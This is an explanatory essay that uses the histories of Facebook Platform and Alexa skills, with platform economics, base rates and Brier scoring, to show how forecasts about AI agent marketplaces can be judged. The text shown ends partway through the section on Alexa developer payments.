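# What Failed Conversational-Platform Ecosystems Teach About Forecasting AI Agent Marketplaces

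## What a platform forecast claims and how to score it

A software platform, such as Microsoft Windows or the iPhone, is a product that lets outside developers build things and offer them to the product's users. Since 2007 several technology companies have tried to turn other popular products into platforms. Facebook opened its social network to outside developers and later did the same with its messaging service, Messenger. Amazon opened its voice assistant, Alexa, and OpenAI opened its chatbot, ChatGPT. Around these launches, executives, investors and analysts predicted that people would soon get much of their software on these platforms instead of from websites or phone apps. Such a prediction is a platform-shift forecast. In 2025 and 2026 forecasters turned to AI agents and agent marketplaces. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, files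 or other services. Agent marketplaces are stores and directories where outside developers offer agents, or tools and instructions for agents.

### Owners, developers and users

*Industry Platforms and Ecosystem Innovation* (Gawer and Cusumano, 2013) defines an industry platform as a product, service or technology on which outside firms can build complementary products. The platform owner is the company that runs the platform and sets its rules. Outside developers are the people and firms who build for it. Economists call them complementors because higher sales of their products raise demand for the platform, and vice versa. A listing is any item in the owner's store or directory, whether or not anybody uses it. The ecosystem is the platform together with its outside developers, what they offer and its users.

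Yoffie (2019) separates innovation platforms, where other firms add products to a core technology (Android, Amazon Web Services), from transaction platforms, which help people exchange information, goods or services (Airbnb, Uber). A dating site is purely a transaction platform because its two sides need each other but nobody builds anything on it. Many companies run both kinds. Eastwood points out in *Digital platforms* that Facebook began by connecting people and only later let outsiders make games and other add-ons. An app store also combines the two, since it matches buyers with sellers who have written software for the underlying system.

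The difference matters to a forecaster because a landlord on Airbnb already owns the flat, while a developer has to spend money on software before knowing whether anyone will want it. The developer therefore has to bet on the future size of the audience.

The definition of a platform can also bias a forecast. In Communications of the ACM, Michael Cusumano treats a self-reinforcing loop between users and applications as the usual sign that a new innovation platform exists. Pierre Azoulay of MIT prefers to define platforms by their structure. In MIT Sloan Executive Education's *Key Takeaways from: When AI Agents Join the Platform*, he proposes a simple test, which is to name the "sides", or groups, that the product brings together. Azoulay's definition is safer for forecasting, because counting only products with a working loop leaves out the failures and makes platforms seem to succeed nearly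 always.

### Why forecasts swing between boom and collapse

A cross-side effect occurs when people on one side of a platform gain as the other side grows. A same-side effect works within one group, as when a person joins Facebook because friends are there. Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2006) illustrate the cross-side effect with Microsoft's Xbox, where more games bring in more players, and more players bring in more studios willing to pay for a licence. The loop also runs in reverse, because if players leave, studios stop making games, and more players leave.

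Boudreau (2021), in *Promoting Platform Takeoff and Self-Fulfilling Expectations*, reduces the problem to two people. Joining costs each of them $1 and is worth $2 if both join, but nothing if only one does. Both joining and neither joining are therefore stable outcomes. The payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs, because that depends on what each person expects the other to do.

With many people, the same logic produces a threshold called the critical mass. *Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms* (ten Kate and Niels, 2024) measures each cross-side effect as a ratio of percentages and multiplies the two. Suppose 10% more developers bring 5% more users, a strength of 0.5, and 10% more users bring 30% more developers, a strength of 3. The product is 1.5, so 10% more developers lead, through the extra users, to another 15%, and growth feeds on itself until the market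 matures. A 10% loss feeds on itself in the same way. At a balance point where the product is above 1, ten Kate and Niels write, "A bit more makes the network explode; a bit less makes it implode." If 10% more users bring only 10% more developers, the product falls to 0.5, and a 10% gain leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and eventually dies out.

This is why the forecasts are so extreme. Forecasters can reasonably predict either a boom or a collapse, depending on whether they think a platform is just above or just below the threshold. The developer count in the first weeks isn't enough to determine which forecast is right. A boom doesn't go on forever, either. Gawer and Cusumano cite research on mobile computing in which, past some point, having a large number of developers discouraged others from joining.

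Facebook and ChatGPT still had to attract users to outside software, because the hundreds of millions of people already there had come for something else. Asking a voice assistant to set a kitchen timer does not bring a person into the market for outside software on it. The user side of the loop includes only people who open what developers have made and then open it again. The economist David Evans adds, in PYMNTS's *Ignition Strategies*, that early users try the platform, judge its value, and stop coming back if it does not grow quickly enough. In the formal model in *Failure to Launch* (Evans and Schmalensee, 2010), a platform of this sort must win enough members on both sides to launch at all.

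Since expectations matter so much, an owner's forecast is partly an attempt to make it come true. Boudreau tested whether this works during the launch of a university's online platform for building connected devices. Email invitations went to 16,349 students and graduates, and some, picked at random, stated how many members the organisers expected that year: 2,500, 10,000 or 25,000. On average, about 5% of people joined. Stating an expectation cut that by about one percentage point, and the smallest number clearly reduced sign-ups. Larger numbers did better than small ones, but never reliably better than giving no number, and once the platform had passed 1,000 members the forecasts made no detectable difference. This was one campaign at one university, but it gives owners a reason to avoid modest public predictions and everyone else a reason not to treat an owner's prediction as independent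 evidence.

### The five claims

The forecast "This will be the next app store" contains at least five claims, each of which can be right or wrong. The division below is a working tool for comparing cases, not a standard from the literature.

| Claim | What the forecaster asserts | What would settle it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | People use the host product | Active users of the host in a stated month | Devices shipped, accounts opened |
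| Supply | Outside developers build for it | Working listings that their makers still maintain at a stated date | Sign-ups to a developer programme |
| Repeat use | People return to what developers build | The share of a listing's new users who are still active after a stated time | Total installs or first visits |
| Income | Developers earn enough to continue | What a typical developer earns, set against costs | The sum paid to all developers, or the story of one who got rich |
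| Replacement | The older platform loses out | A fall in time, spending or transactions on the older platform that people have moved to the new one | Growth of the new platform alone |

Retention measures repeat use as the share of new users still active after a stated time, such as the second week. If 1,000 people try a listing and 60 use it in the following week, second-week retention is 6%. Income depends heavily on usage concentration, the share of all use that goes to the few most popular listings. A store can pay out a great deal of money while nearly all of its developers earn nothing, so the table includes a question about a typical developer. Gawer and Cusumano (2007) write in *Strategies for Platform-Leader Wannabes* that a company creating a platform has to give other firms a reason to invest in add-ons and "to keep at it over time".

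Two mechanisms connect these claims, distribution and absorption. Distribution is how users find listings, for example through search, a feed, recommendations or a spoken name. Without it, supply never turns into use, however good the listings are. Absorption happens when the platform owner's product takes over what outside listings did, leaving them without a purpose. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, in Hardcore Software's *Ultimate Guide to Platforms*, describes companies that extended Windows and did well until Microsoft built the same ability into Windows or Office. Absorption need not be malicious. In Gawer and Cusumano's account, Intel began making some components itself because outside suppliers were too slow to support its new processors. Users may well benefit, but absorption still weakens the income claim. It also reduces supply, because developers who expect it have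 less reason to build.

The five claims come roughly in order, each depending on the ones before it, and a forecast that asserts all five is right only if all five hold. Suppose reach has a 70% chance, supply has a 70% chance if reach comes true, repeat use has a 70% chance if both do, and so on. The chance that all the claims so far hold falls from 70% to 49%, 34%, 24% and finally 17%, even though each step is more likely than not. For all five to have even odds, each step would need about an 87% chance.

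A sceptic can misuse this arithmetic by splitting any plan into forty steps and giving each a 90% chance, which makes the plan look impossible. To guard against this, each percentage should assume that the earlier claims came true. The claims support one another, so if millions of people come back to listings every week, income is much more likely than it looked at launch, and the later percentages should rise to reflect that. Forecasters should also be scored only on the claims they made. Someone who predicted only that developers would build a great many listings has made just the supply claim. Even with these cautions, a set of claims can never be more likely to all come true than the least likely claim in it.

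### Base rates and reference classes

The usual advice for choosing a probability such as 70% is to start with the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If two of ten comparable launches did what forecasters predicted, the base rate is 20%. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this approach the outside view. Forecasters taking the inside view instead build their estimate from the details, plans and obstacles of the case at hand.

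There is decent evidence that forecasters who reason from comparable cases are more accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, analysed people's written reasons for their forecasts in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. They trained a text classifier to recognise this kind of reasoning and found that the better forecasters used it more. This is a correlation, and good forecasters may be good for other reasons. But training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also moved people's written reasoning towards that of the best forecasters.

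The hard part is choosing the reference class. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), a guide to forecasting from reference classes, says the class should be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable, but these demands conflict. The BCG Henderson Institute found that fewer than 15% of business ecosystems were sustainable in the long run, but that large class includes many ecosystems unlike a chatbot store. A class of only chatbot stores would be closely comparable but would have hardly any members.

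Small reference classes also produce misleading zeros. Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, warns that a base rate of 0% is rarely sensible. A common correction, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so zero successes in five cases becomes one in seven, or about 14%. Beck also discusses whether the past still applies, a question that enthusiasts for a new platform will raise. His test is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and when in doubt he advises keeping the base rate. He also warns against being too cautious about departing from it, citing his own mistake of relying too heavily on the 30 years before the pandemic, when US inflation never passed 5%.

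### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, grades probabilities once the outcomes are known. Each forecast is a number from 0 to 1, and each outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared difference between the two, averaged over all of a person's forecasts, and lower is better. If a new store fails to reach some target, an analyst who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.9² = 0.81, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04. If the store reaches the target, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.64. An analyst who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

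Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scheme that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. The algebra is short. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the forecaster, and it vanishes when f equals p. Bluffing in either direction costs points on average. (Brier's own scale runs from 0 to 2, because he added up the errors for rain and for no rain; as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows, that exactly doubles the score for yes-or-no questions.)

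The base rate then becomes the baseline for judging forecasts. If two launches in ten succeed, someone who knows nothing about any of them and always forecasts 20% will average a Brier score of 0.16. An enthusiast who always forecasts 90% will average 0.65.

A forecast can be scored only if someone can assign its outcome a 1 or a 0, which requires a date, a threshold and a measure. The tournament questions that Karvetski and colleagues reproduce have all three. One was whether an Ebola outbreak in the Congo would pass 3,500 cumulative cases before 1 October 2019, according to a named database. A platform question in the same form might be whether, by the end of 2027, at least a quarter of the people who try an outside agent in a given marketplace will use it again in the second week, according to the owner's published figures.

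Careful people often make much looser forecasts. In August 2007, a few weeks after the first iPhone went on sale, Gawer and Cusumano listed excellent products whose makers had overlooked their potential as platforms. They added that "Apple may be making the same mistake with the new iPhone", because only a few phone companies were allowed to sell it. But "may" fits any outcome, and without a date nobody can say when to check. Flat statements such as "This will replace apps", the favourite form at product launches, have no probability attached. One can read such a statement as 100%, which gets the worst possible Brier score of 1 if it fails, or mark each of the five claims true or false instead of using the Brier score.

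## Facebook Platform, 2007 to 2015

On 24 May 2007 Facebook began letting outside developers put their own software inside its social network. The site had 24 million members, far fewer than its rival MySpace. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented Facebook Platform to more than 750 developers and business partners in San Francisco, and 65 companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, brought 85 finished apps. According to the launch statement (Facebook, 2007), an app could have its own pages within the site, a box on a user's profile page and a way of reaching the user's friends. Developers ran their apps on their own servers and could carry advertising or sell things on their pages. At first Facebook took no share of the revenue.

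### The forecasts

Zuckerberg compared the new platform to Microsoft Windows. He told Kirkpatrick (2007), for the Fortune article *Facebook's plan to hook up the world*, that he wanted to turn Facebook into "something of an operating system". He promised developers "the most powerful distribution mechanism that's been created in a generation". Max Levchin, a PayPal co-founder whose new company Slide made Facebook apps, expected firms like Adobe and Intuit to grow up inside Facebook, and suggested building the next eBay there. Peter Thiel, an investor on Facebook's board, thought Facebook might become as valuable as Yahoo or eBay, or even Google. Dustin Moskovitz, another Facebook founder, had a note on his account predicting that the site would saturate the world's population by 2010, and added that it wasn't a joke.

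Outsiders were excited too. The morning after the launch, Fortt (2007) wrote in *Why Facebook is smarter than the rest of the Web* that Facebook had "changed social networking forever". Three weeks later Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape, argued in *Analyzing Facebook Platform, three weeks* (2007) that a product outsiders can program always beats a closed one in the end, as the personal computer had beaten the Wang word processor. In September the investor Lee Lorenzen, whose firm invested only in companies making Facebook apps, called Facebook "God's gift to developers" (quoted in a Saylor Academy business textbook). In October Microsoft bought a small stake at a price that valued Facebook at $15 billion.

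Most of these people had a financial stake in the result. Two of them also named risks. Andreessen told developers that they would be "living in Facebook's world" and not creating their own. Kirkpatrick wrote that the viral spread of apps could break down if people received too many messages about what their friends were doing. He gave no date or probability, but he identified the right mechanism before outside apps had had time to annoy users.

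### How an app spread

The idea came from Facebook's own photo feature, which was rudimentary when it appeared in 2005 but soon drew more traffic than any other photo site. In Fortune's *Facebook's new face* (2007), Zuckerberg said this was because members quickly learned when friends had uploaded pictures and went to look. Facebook would now give outside apps the same publicity.

When somebody added an app, a box with its content appeared on their profile page, with a button that let visitors add it too. Facebook could also put a story about it into the News Feed, the stream of updates on friends' home pages. The app would usually ask its new user to invite more friends. When a user did something in the app, such as throwing a virtual punch at a friend, it sent out notifications that brought existing users back and also reached people who had never seen it. A friend could add the app with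 one click, and then their own friends began to hear about it.

Users rarely found apps by looking for them. Claussen, Kretschmer and Mayrhofer, in *The effects of rewarding user engagement*, cite Facebook's figure that less than 0.5% of installations began in its app directory, which the company closed in July 2011. Apps spread mainly through messages among friends, and Facebook decided how many of those an app could send.

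A hypothetical example shows how much depended on that decision. Suppose each new user's invitations and feed stories reach 50 friends, and 3% of them add the app. Each user then brings in 1.5 more, so 1,000 users bring in 1,500, those bring in 2,250, and the tenth round adds nearly 58,000. If the same app's messages reach only 20 friends, each user brings in 0.6 more, and the original 1,000 lead to about 1,500 more before growth stops. This is the same critical-mass threshold as before, but here the platform owner can move a developer across it by changing a setting.

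Apps could gain users very quickly in the platform's first weeks. iLike, an app for sharing musical tastes, gained 10,000 users in its first 12 hours, 10,000 in the next three and 30,000 in the five after that. Its makers had started with two servers and were soon begging other companies for spare ones. About two weeks after that appeal, iLike had 3 million users and was adding 300,000 a day. Some very small teams also managed success on this scale, so Andreessen was partly wrong to conclude that only large companies and well-funded startups could cope with it. According to Saylor Academy, 73 students in a ten-week Stanford class built apps that together received more than 16 million installations.

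### Installations and use

The publisher Tim O'Reilly released the first widely quoted count of Facebook apps in October 2007, and Boing Boing's *Long Tail vs. Short Head look at Facebook applications* (2007) reported it. Of nearly 5,000 apps, 84 accounted for 87% of all use, and only 45 had more than 100,000 active users. Adweek's *The Longtail of Facebook* reported that the top 1% of apps had 74% of use and the top 20% had 98%, which left about 4,000 apps to share the last 2%. CBS News' *Should You Jump on the Facebook App Bandwagon?* pointed out that Facebook had made many of the 84 apps itself.

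The trend was not encouraging for newcomers either. Elegant Hack's *watch the alpha geeks*, which contains notes on a talk O'Reilly gave that month, puts the growth of apps at 2% a day and of Facebook at 1.14%. At those rates the number of apps doubles every 35 days and the number of users every 61, so the number of users per app keeps falling.

*Poking Facebook* (Gjoka, Markopoulou and Sirivianos, 2008) draws on 170 days of daily installation and active-user figures, up to mid-February 2008, from Adonomics, a service that tracked Facebook apps. It also uses the lists of installed apps on about 300,000 public profiles. By the end of the period there were 866 million installations of 16,700 apps, or roughly a dozen for every member. Installations kept rising while average user activity fell. The most popular apps tended to stay popular, with only 17 different apps appearing in the daily top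 five over the 170 days.

An app's installation count includes people who added it and never came back. In data that Claussen and colleagues gathered on 7,784 apps, the average app had about 150,000 installations and 7,260 daily users in the ten weeks before a rule change in February 2008. Daily users were therefore about 5% of installations. Over the next ten weeks, the averages were 160,000 and 4,620, or about 3%.

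Nazir, Raza and Chuah built three Facebook apps that attracted more than 8 million users, and reported data on their use in *Unveiling Facebook* (2008). About 3.4 million people played the oldest, a game called Fighters' Club, in the nine months after its launch. During three weeks in March and April 2008, 43,669 people started, joined or struck a blow in a fight, a little over 1% of everyone who had ever played. They performed 25.9 million actions, nearly 600 each on average. The two newer apps, which let people send hugs or declare affection for friends, had larger shares of active users, but they had existed for only two and four months. These figures fit a common pattern in which millions try an app briefly and a small core goes on to use it heavily, though they are not retention rates.

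People also used Facebook apps for smaller things than Levchin had imagined. O'Reilly (2008) sorted 261 of the most-used apps by purpose and found that decorating messages and sending "pokes" made up 26% of daily activity. Comparing yourself with friends made up 12%, social games 11%, and choosing "top friends" and decorating profiles about 10% each.

### Facebook rations the messages

Each developer gained by sending more messages, while the annoyance affected Facebook as a whole, so developers had good reason to send as many as the rules allowed. In the summer of 2007, Facebook allowed nearly everything. Two message-board apps, FunWall and Super Wall, quickly reached millions of users by sending many messages, according to O'Reilly's *Understanding Allocations*, part of a handbook for Facebook developers.

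Facebook began limiting app invitations almost immediately. Users could originally invite all their friends to an app at once. Adweek's *Facebook Placing Limits on App Virality* summarised a letter in which an anonymous developer complained that Facebook had reduced this to ten at a time and then to ten a day. Some developers evaded the cap by showing one invitation screen after another. In October 2007, the blogger Anil Dash was already asking in *Okay, Fine* whether any new Facebook app would ever become popular again.

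In February 2008 Facebook replaced its fixed limits, then 40 notifications per user per day and 20 invitations, with limits that depended on how people responded. An app could send more notifications if users clicked on them, and fewer if users ignored them or reported them as spam. Facebook also banned a common trick in which an app promised a result, such as a quiz score, and then withheld it until the user had invited friends. Jeffries (2008) called this an "invitation ransom" in *Forced Invites and Unwelcome Communications*, a post on Facebook's developer blog.

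Claussen and colleagues studied the move to response-based limits by comparing daily data from every app's directory page in the ten weeks before the change and the ten weeks after. Apps launched after the change had user ratings about 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale. Fewer apps were rated one to four and more were rated five, so the new rule had done more than drive out the worst apps. A high rating also became a better predictor of how many active users an app had, and apps lost users more slowly as they aged. But the typical app's number of active users fell by 11.7%, after adjusting for its age, installations and updates.

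This is good evidence that platform owners can raise quality without vetting each listing, and it is one of the few measured effects of any platform rule. But it covers one rule in one spring, and the rule applied to every app at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare against. Claussen and colleagues also had no revenue data. A developer whose app improved while its audience shrank may well have ended up poorer.

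Two years later Facebook went further and stopped delivering app notifications altogether from 1 March 2010. Grimaldi (2010) told developers about the change in *Continuing to Simplify Facebook* and suggested email and on-site counters as substitutes. The change was reasonable, since Facebook counted more than 500,000 apps and no user could have tolerated messages from even a small fraction of them. But developers had built their businesses on a free channel whose capacity they shared with every rival, and only Facebook could decide how much of it each could use.

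### Zynga

Zynga was the most successful company on Facebook Platform and the one most dependent on it. Mark Pincus started it in 2007 with a poker game. Its games, such as FarmVille and Mafia Wars, were free to play, and it earned most of its money by selling virtual goods inside them. FarmVille had 43 million monthly players within 100 days of its launch. Revenue rose from $19 million in 2008 to $597 million in 2010, when Zynga made its first annual profit, $91 million, according to the *Form S-1* it filed in 2011 to go public. Revenue reached $1.14 billion in 2011, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year.

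About 95% of that revenue came through Facebook, according to Reuters' *Can Zynga break free from Facebook* (2011). Most players arrived through free channels. Zynga told investors that its number of players on Facebook declined when Facebook restricted those channels in early 2010. Across all platforms, its average daily players fell from 67 million in the first quarter of 2010 to 62 million a year later, even though it had released CityVille, which gained 61 million monthly players in its first 50 days.

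Facebook next required games to take payment in its own virtual currency, Facebook Credits, and kept 30% of what players spent. Zynga resisted, then agreed in 2010 to a contract that ran until May 2015. It moved its games to Credits between July 2010 and April 2011, and from then on received 70% of what players spent on Credits in those games. Zynga accounted for 12% of Facebook's revenue in 2011, according to Adweek's *Zynga made up 12% of Facebook's revenue in 2011*. That was far less than the 95% of Zynga's revenue that came through Facebook, and Facebook could change its terms for all developers whenever it liked.

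Zynga's 2011 share prospectus warned that Facebook could harm it by limiting access to the platform, raising fees, favouring a competitor, making its own games, or changing how apps could obtain users' personal information. Facebook announced a change of the last kind in April 2014, when it said that an app would no longer be able to read information about a user's friends unless those friends used the app too. The rule applied to new apps immediately and to existing ones from April 2015, a year before Facebook invited developers back to build bots for Messenger. The change protected people who had never agreed to share anything, but it also removed much of what the 2007 launch had offered, since apps could no longer see a new user's whole circle of friends.

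### How the five claims came out

Forecasters were right that Facebook would reach far more people. It grew from 24 million members at the launch to 750 million users by September 2011. It is harder to say how much of that growth came from the platform. Nazir and colleagues report that traffic rose by about 30% in the week after the launch, but Facebook had also opened membership to the general public the previous autumn. Moskovitz's forecast for 2010 was badly wrong, as well under a tenth of the world's population used Facebook then.

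They were also right about supply, by a wide margin. The platform had 24,000 apps after one year and more than 550,000 by May 2010, according to company figures reproduced in *Facebook Platform* (2011). But even on this platform, sign-ups were a poor guide to the number of apps. In the first year Facebook counted 400,000 developers and entrepreneurs, roughly 17 for every app.

People kept using Facebook apps as a category, but most individual apps failed to hold them. In May 2010, more than 70% of Facebook users were using some app every month. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson, who had invested in the field, wrote in AVC's *Facebook Platform* in January 2008 that last month's hot app was "nowhere to be seen this month". The claim that mattered to developers, that users would come back to the apps they had built, held only for a few games.

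The strongest evidence that the platform succeeded is the income from its apps. The Stanford students' apps earned more than half a million dollars from advertising. Two brothers in Kolkata made about $25,000 a month from Scrabulous, a copy of Scrabble, until it closed because they had no right to the game. VideoEgg, an advertising company, reported sales of almost $1 million a month across Facebook apps in early 2008. However, a reader of Wilson's blog had heard that most of the early money came from venture-backed app makers paying one another for installations, and Wilson replied that this had been true until a month or so earlier.

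Nobody seems to have published what a typical developer earned. It can't have been much, since fewer than one app in a hundred had more than 100,000 active users in October 2007. One commenter on the same post was making about $5 a month from an app with 114 users. Yet a 2007 forecast that a Facebook developer would pass $1 billion in annual revenue within five years would have been right. The income claim holds only for a handful of companies, for about four or five years.

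Facebook Platform and its games did not replace websites or the programs people installed on their computers. In September 2011, Fortune's *Can Facebook become the web* still described Zuckerberg as building "the web itself". By then Apple's App Store, which opened in 2008, was competing for the same developers, and Zynga was telling its investors that it would expand on iPhones and Android phones.

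Facebook also let outside websites connect to its accounts, and this part of the platform lasted, though it was not the part that Levchin and Lorenzen were excited about. Facebook Login, which lets people sign in elsewhere with their Facebook accounts, is still in use. By May 2010 more than 250,000 websites had connected to Facebook in some way, and over 100 million people were using its features on other companies' sites. Forecasters in 2007 expected software to move into Facebook, but much of it stayed on the web and on phones and used Facebook accounts to identify people.

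## Alexa skills, 2015 to 2026

In 2015, Amazon invited outside developers to write voice apps, which it calls skills, for Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo smart speakers. Facebook apps had spread because one person's activity showed up on friends' pages. The Echo had no such pages, and the first models had no screen, so people had to find skills some other way.

### How a skill works

*Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (Seymour, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alexa handles a request such as "Alexa, open" followed by the name of a trivia game. The speaker sends the audio to Amazon's servers, which transcribe it, work out which skill the user wants and match the request to one of that skill's intents. An intent is one thing the skill can do, such as starting a new round or reading out the score. The developer defines the intents and supplies sample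 phrases for each. The developer's code runs on a server, not on the speaker, and Amazon turns its reply into speech.

Users normally had to enable a skill in Alexa's companion phone app before using it, and approve any request for details such as their address. Amazon let users open some popular skills without enabling them. It tested every skill before listing it, a process called certification, and again if the developer changed the phrases the skill recognised.

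To use a skill, the user has to remember that it exists, recall its name and say it in a way that Alexa recognises. A phone app leaves an icon on the screen, but a skill leaves no visible reminder, and one developer told Seymour and colleagues that "it instantly falls out of your brain". Names don't have to be unique, and more than a quarter of Alexa skills had a name that was identical to another skill's or sounded very similar. Another developer named a skill after an existing website to keep the brand, and called this a "horrible mistake", because names chosen for reading are often awkward to say. A commenter on the hobbyist site Hackaday recalled having to work out about once a month why Alexa would no longer open Sleep Sounds, the household's favourite skill.

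Browsing was also hard because a listener can't take in ten spoken results and choose among them (Fortune, 2017), so a voice assistant offers only a few. Amazon tried emailing recommendations to Echo owners and referring them to the Alexa phone app, but people who had to pick up a phone to find a skill could just as well use a phone app instead of the skill.

### What forecasters expected

The most repeated forecast about voice was a misquotation. Dataconomy's *In 5 Years, 50% of Our Search Queries Will Be on Speech* (2014) reported that Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had predicted in September 2014 that at least half of all searches would use speech or images within five years. Marketers dropped the mention of images, changed the date to 2020 and credited the research firm comScore. When Brodie Clark, who writes about search marketing, asked comScore,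 the firm replied that it had not published the prediction and that it came from Ng.

Nobody can score this forecast precisely because there was little real data on voice use, as Perficient's *Voice search may not be as big as you think it is* (2020) noted. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* (2019) cites estimates of about 13% for 2019 without naming their source. If that is roughly right, the popular version was too high by a factor of nearly four, and Ng's original would have been right only if images had supplied another 37%. A survey by the software company Adobe helped keep the figure circulating by finding that 48% of consumers used voice for general web searches. But that is a share of people, so someone who speaks one search a month counts as much as someone who speaks fifty.

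Business Insider's *Amazon's Echo and Alexa could add $11 billion in revenue by 2020* (2016) reported that in September 2016 Neil Doshi of the bank Mizuho expected Alexa to bring Amazon $11 billion by 2020. About $4 billion would come from selling devices. For the other $7 billion, he assumed 113 million devices, guessed that half would be used for shopping, and multiplied by five purchases a year at $25 each. In August 2018 The Information reported that only 2% of Alexa speakers had been used to buy anything from Amazon that year, and that 90% of people who tried it did not try again. Amazon told Quartz that it disagreed with the numbers but gave no others, according to *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018). Replacing Doshi's half with 2% reduces the $7 billion to about $280 million.

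RBC Capital Markets came closest to forecasting an app economy. In 2017 its analysts predicted $10 billion in Alexa revenue by 2020, split between devices and extra shopping. Business Insider's *The 3 ways Amazon's Alexa could snag $10 billion in revenue* quotes their view that "nice things happen" once a platform has more than 100 million devices. Amazon could then sell prominent places in skill search and take a share of skills' earnings, as Apple does with phone apps. By December 2018, RBC expected $18 billion to $19 billion by 2021.

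The part of RBC's forecast that depended on outside developers failed. *Amazon Brings in $1.4 Million in 2019 of Alexa Skill Revenue* (2019), a Voicebot article citing The Information, reports that Amazon's share of purchases inside skills was $1.4 million in the first ten months of 2019, against a target of $5.5 million. The 2018 total was in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, against a target of $5 million. It's harder to say how far off RBC was on total sales. Internal projections put Alexa's fixed costs for 2021 at $4.2 billion and its loss on each device at $5, but these figures don't measure total sales. After Amazon's layoffs in November 2022, Carpenter (2022) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that the company still needed a more profitable outlet for Alexa.

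In February 2018, OC&C Strategy Consultants forecast that US voice shopping sales would rise from $1.8 billion in 2017 to $40 billion by 2022, or about 86% a year, while smart speakers would spread from 13% of American homes to 55%, as Voicebot reported in *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* (2018). Fox Business' *Voice shopping sales to reach $40B by 2022* (2018) instead gave $40 billion as the total for the US and Britain together.

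The research firm eMarketer wrote in *Conversational AI use expands, presents opportunities* (2022) that shopping through smart speakers had "not taken off in a significant way". In the earlier *There's still lackluster enthusiasm for shopping and buying via voice*, eMarketer lowered previous forecasts and expected 22.7 million Americans to buy something through a smart speaker in 2020, with slow growth after that. OC&C had estimated that the average voice shopper spent $300 a year. At that rate, those buyers would spend about $6.8 billion a year, a sixth of the forecast, and probably less if most of them tried it only once.

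### Many skills, few regular users

Developers built many skills for Alexa. The store had 135 skills in early 2016 and 10,000 by February 2017, when Darrow (2017), in *Amazon's Personal Assistant Just Keeps Getting Busier*, noted that Amazon's announcement gave no usage figures. Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Alexa Skill Privacy Practices across Three Years*, used a program to collect skills from Amazon's 11 national stores and removed duplicates. They counted 84,856 skills in May 2019, 111,796 in July 2020 and 124,026 in April 2021. The April 2021 skills came from 50,526 developers.

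Growth was already slowing. Their counts imply a net gain of about 63 skills a day between the first two dates and about 45 a day between the second and third. In the US, developers added 85 new skills a day in 2018, 38 in 2019 and just under 24 in the first nine months of 2020, according to Voicebot's *Amazon Alexa Skill Growth Has Slowed Further in 2020* (2020). Amazon may have welcomed some of this slowdown, because it had begun telling developers that quality mattered more than numbers. Many skills did very little. More than 97% asked for no permission to use a customer's data, and Edu and colleagues give a skill called "Good Morning!" as a typical example.

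The best early evidence on use came from VoiceLabs, a startup that provided usage statistics to voice-app developers. In January 2017 it reported that a new user of a voice app on Alexa or Google Assistant had a 3% chance of being active in the second week. ETCentric's *Alexa, Google Assistant Beset by Zombie Apps, Low Retention* compared this with one-week retention of 13% for Android apps and 11% for iPhone apps. Fortune's *Amazon Echo and Google Home Face Hurdles in Voice App Retention* reported that only 31% of Alexa's 7,000 skills had more than one customer review. VoiceLabs' founder, Adam Marchick, called the neglected ones "zombie apps", though reviews are a crude measure because customers had to go to the phone app or website to leave one.

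Some voice apps kept more than 20% of their new users into the second week, which is better than the average phone app. Repeat use was therefore possible, but few developers had found something people wanted to do repeatedly by voice. *Voice App Retention Doubled In 9 Months According to VoiceLabs Data* (Voicebot, 2017) reported that average retention had risen above 6% by September 2017, still only about half the figure for phone apps. VoiceLabs could probably measure only the apps that used its service, and it stood to benefit if the market grew.

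Amazon itself worried about people losing interest in Alexa. *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (Anand, 2021), a Bloomberg Businessweek article based on internal planning documents from 2018 to 2021, reported that in some years 15% to 25% of new Alexa users had stopped using it by their second week. According to a 2019 memo, within three hours new users had found half of the features they would ever use. Amazon told Voicebot, for *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021), that the three-hour figure dated from 2016 and was no longer accurate, and that the vast majority of customers who registered a device were still active a month later.

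By even the lowest of Amazon's figures, 75% of new users were still talking to Alexa in the second week. VoiceLabs' figures for a voice app were 3% and later 6%. Amazon counted any use of the assistant and VoiceLabs counted use of one app, so some difference is expected, but the gap is so large that people were clearly keeping the speaker and dropping the skills. Amazon's claim that four out of five Alexa users had tried an outside skill is consistent with this, because people can try a skill and never return to it. In a survey by Voicebot and the software firm Voicify, half of smart-speaker users did not look for voice apps.

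Developers often couldn't see where they were losing users. Publishers of Alexa news briefings told Digiday, in *'I'd love to know exactly who is listening'*, that they didn't know who their listeners were or how often they came back.

### Amazon pays the developers

In 2017 Amazon began paying the makers of popular skills monthly through a programme called Alexa Developer Rewards. Amazon based the amounts on how much people used each skill but never published the formula. Developers told Bloomberg in early 2019 that payments were capped at $5,000 a month per skill. Developers with several popular skills could earn more, and some received over $10,000 a month. One professional told Seymour and colleagues that the payments had peaked at "nearly 30 grand a month".

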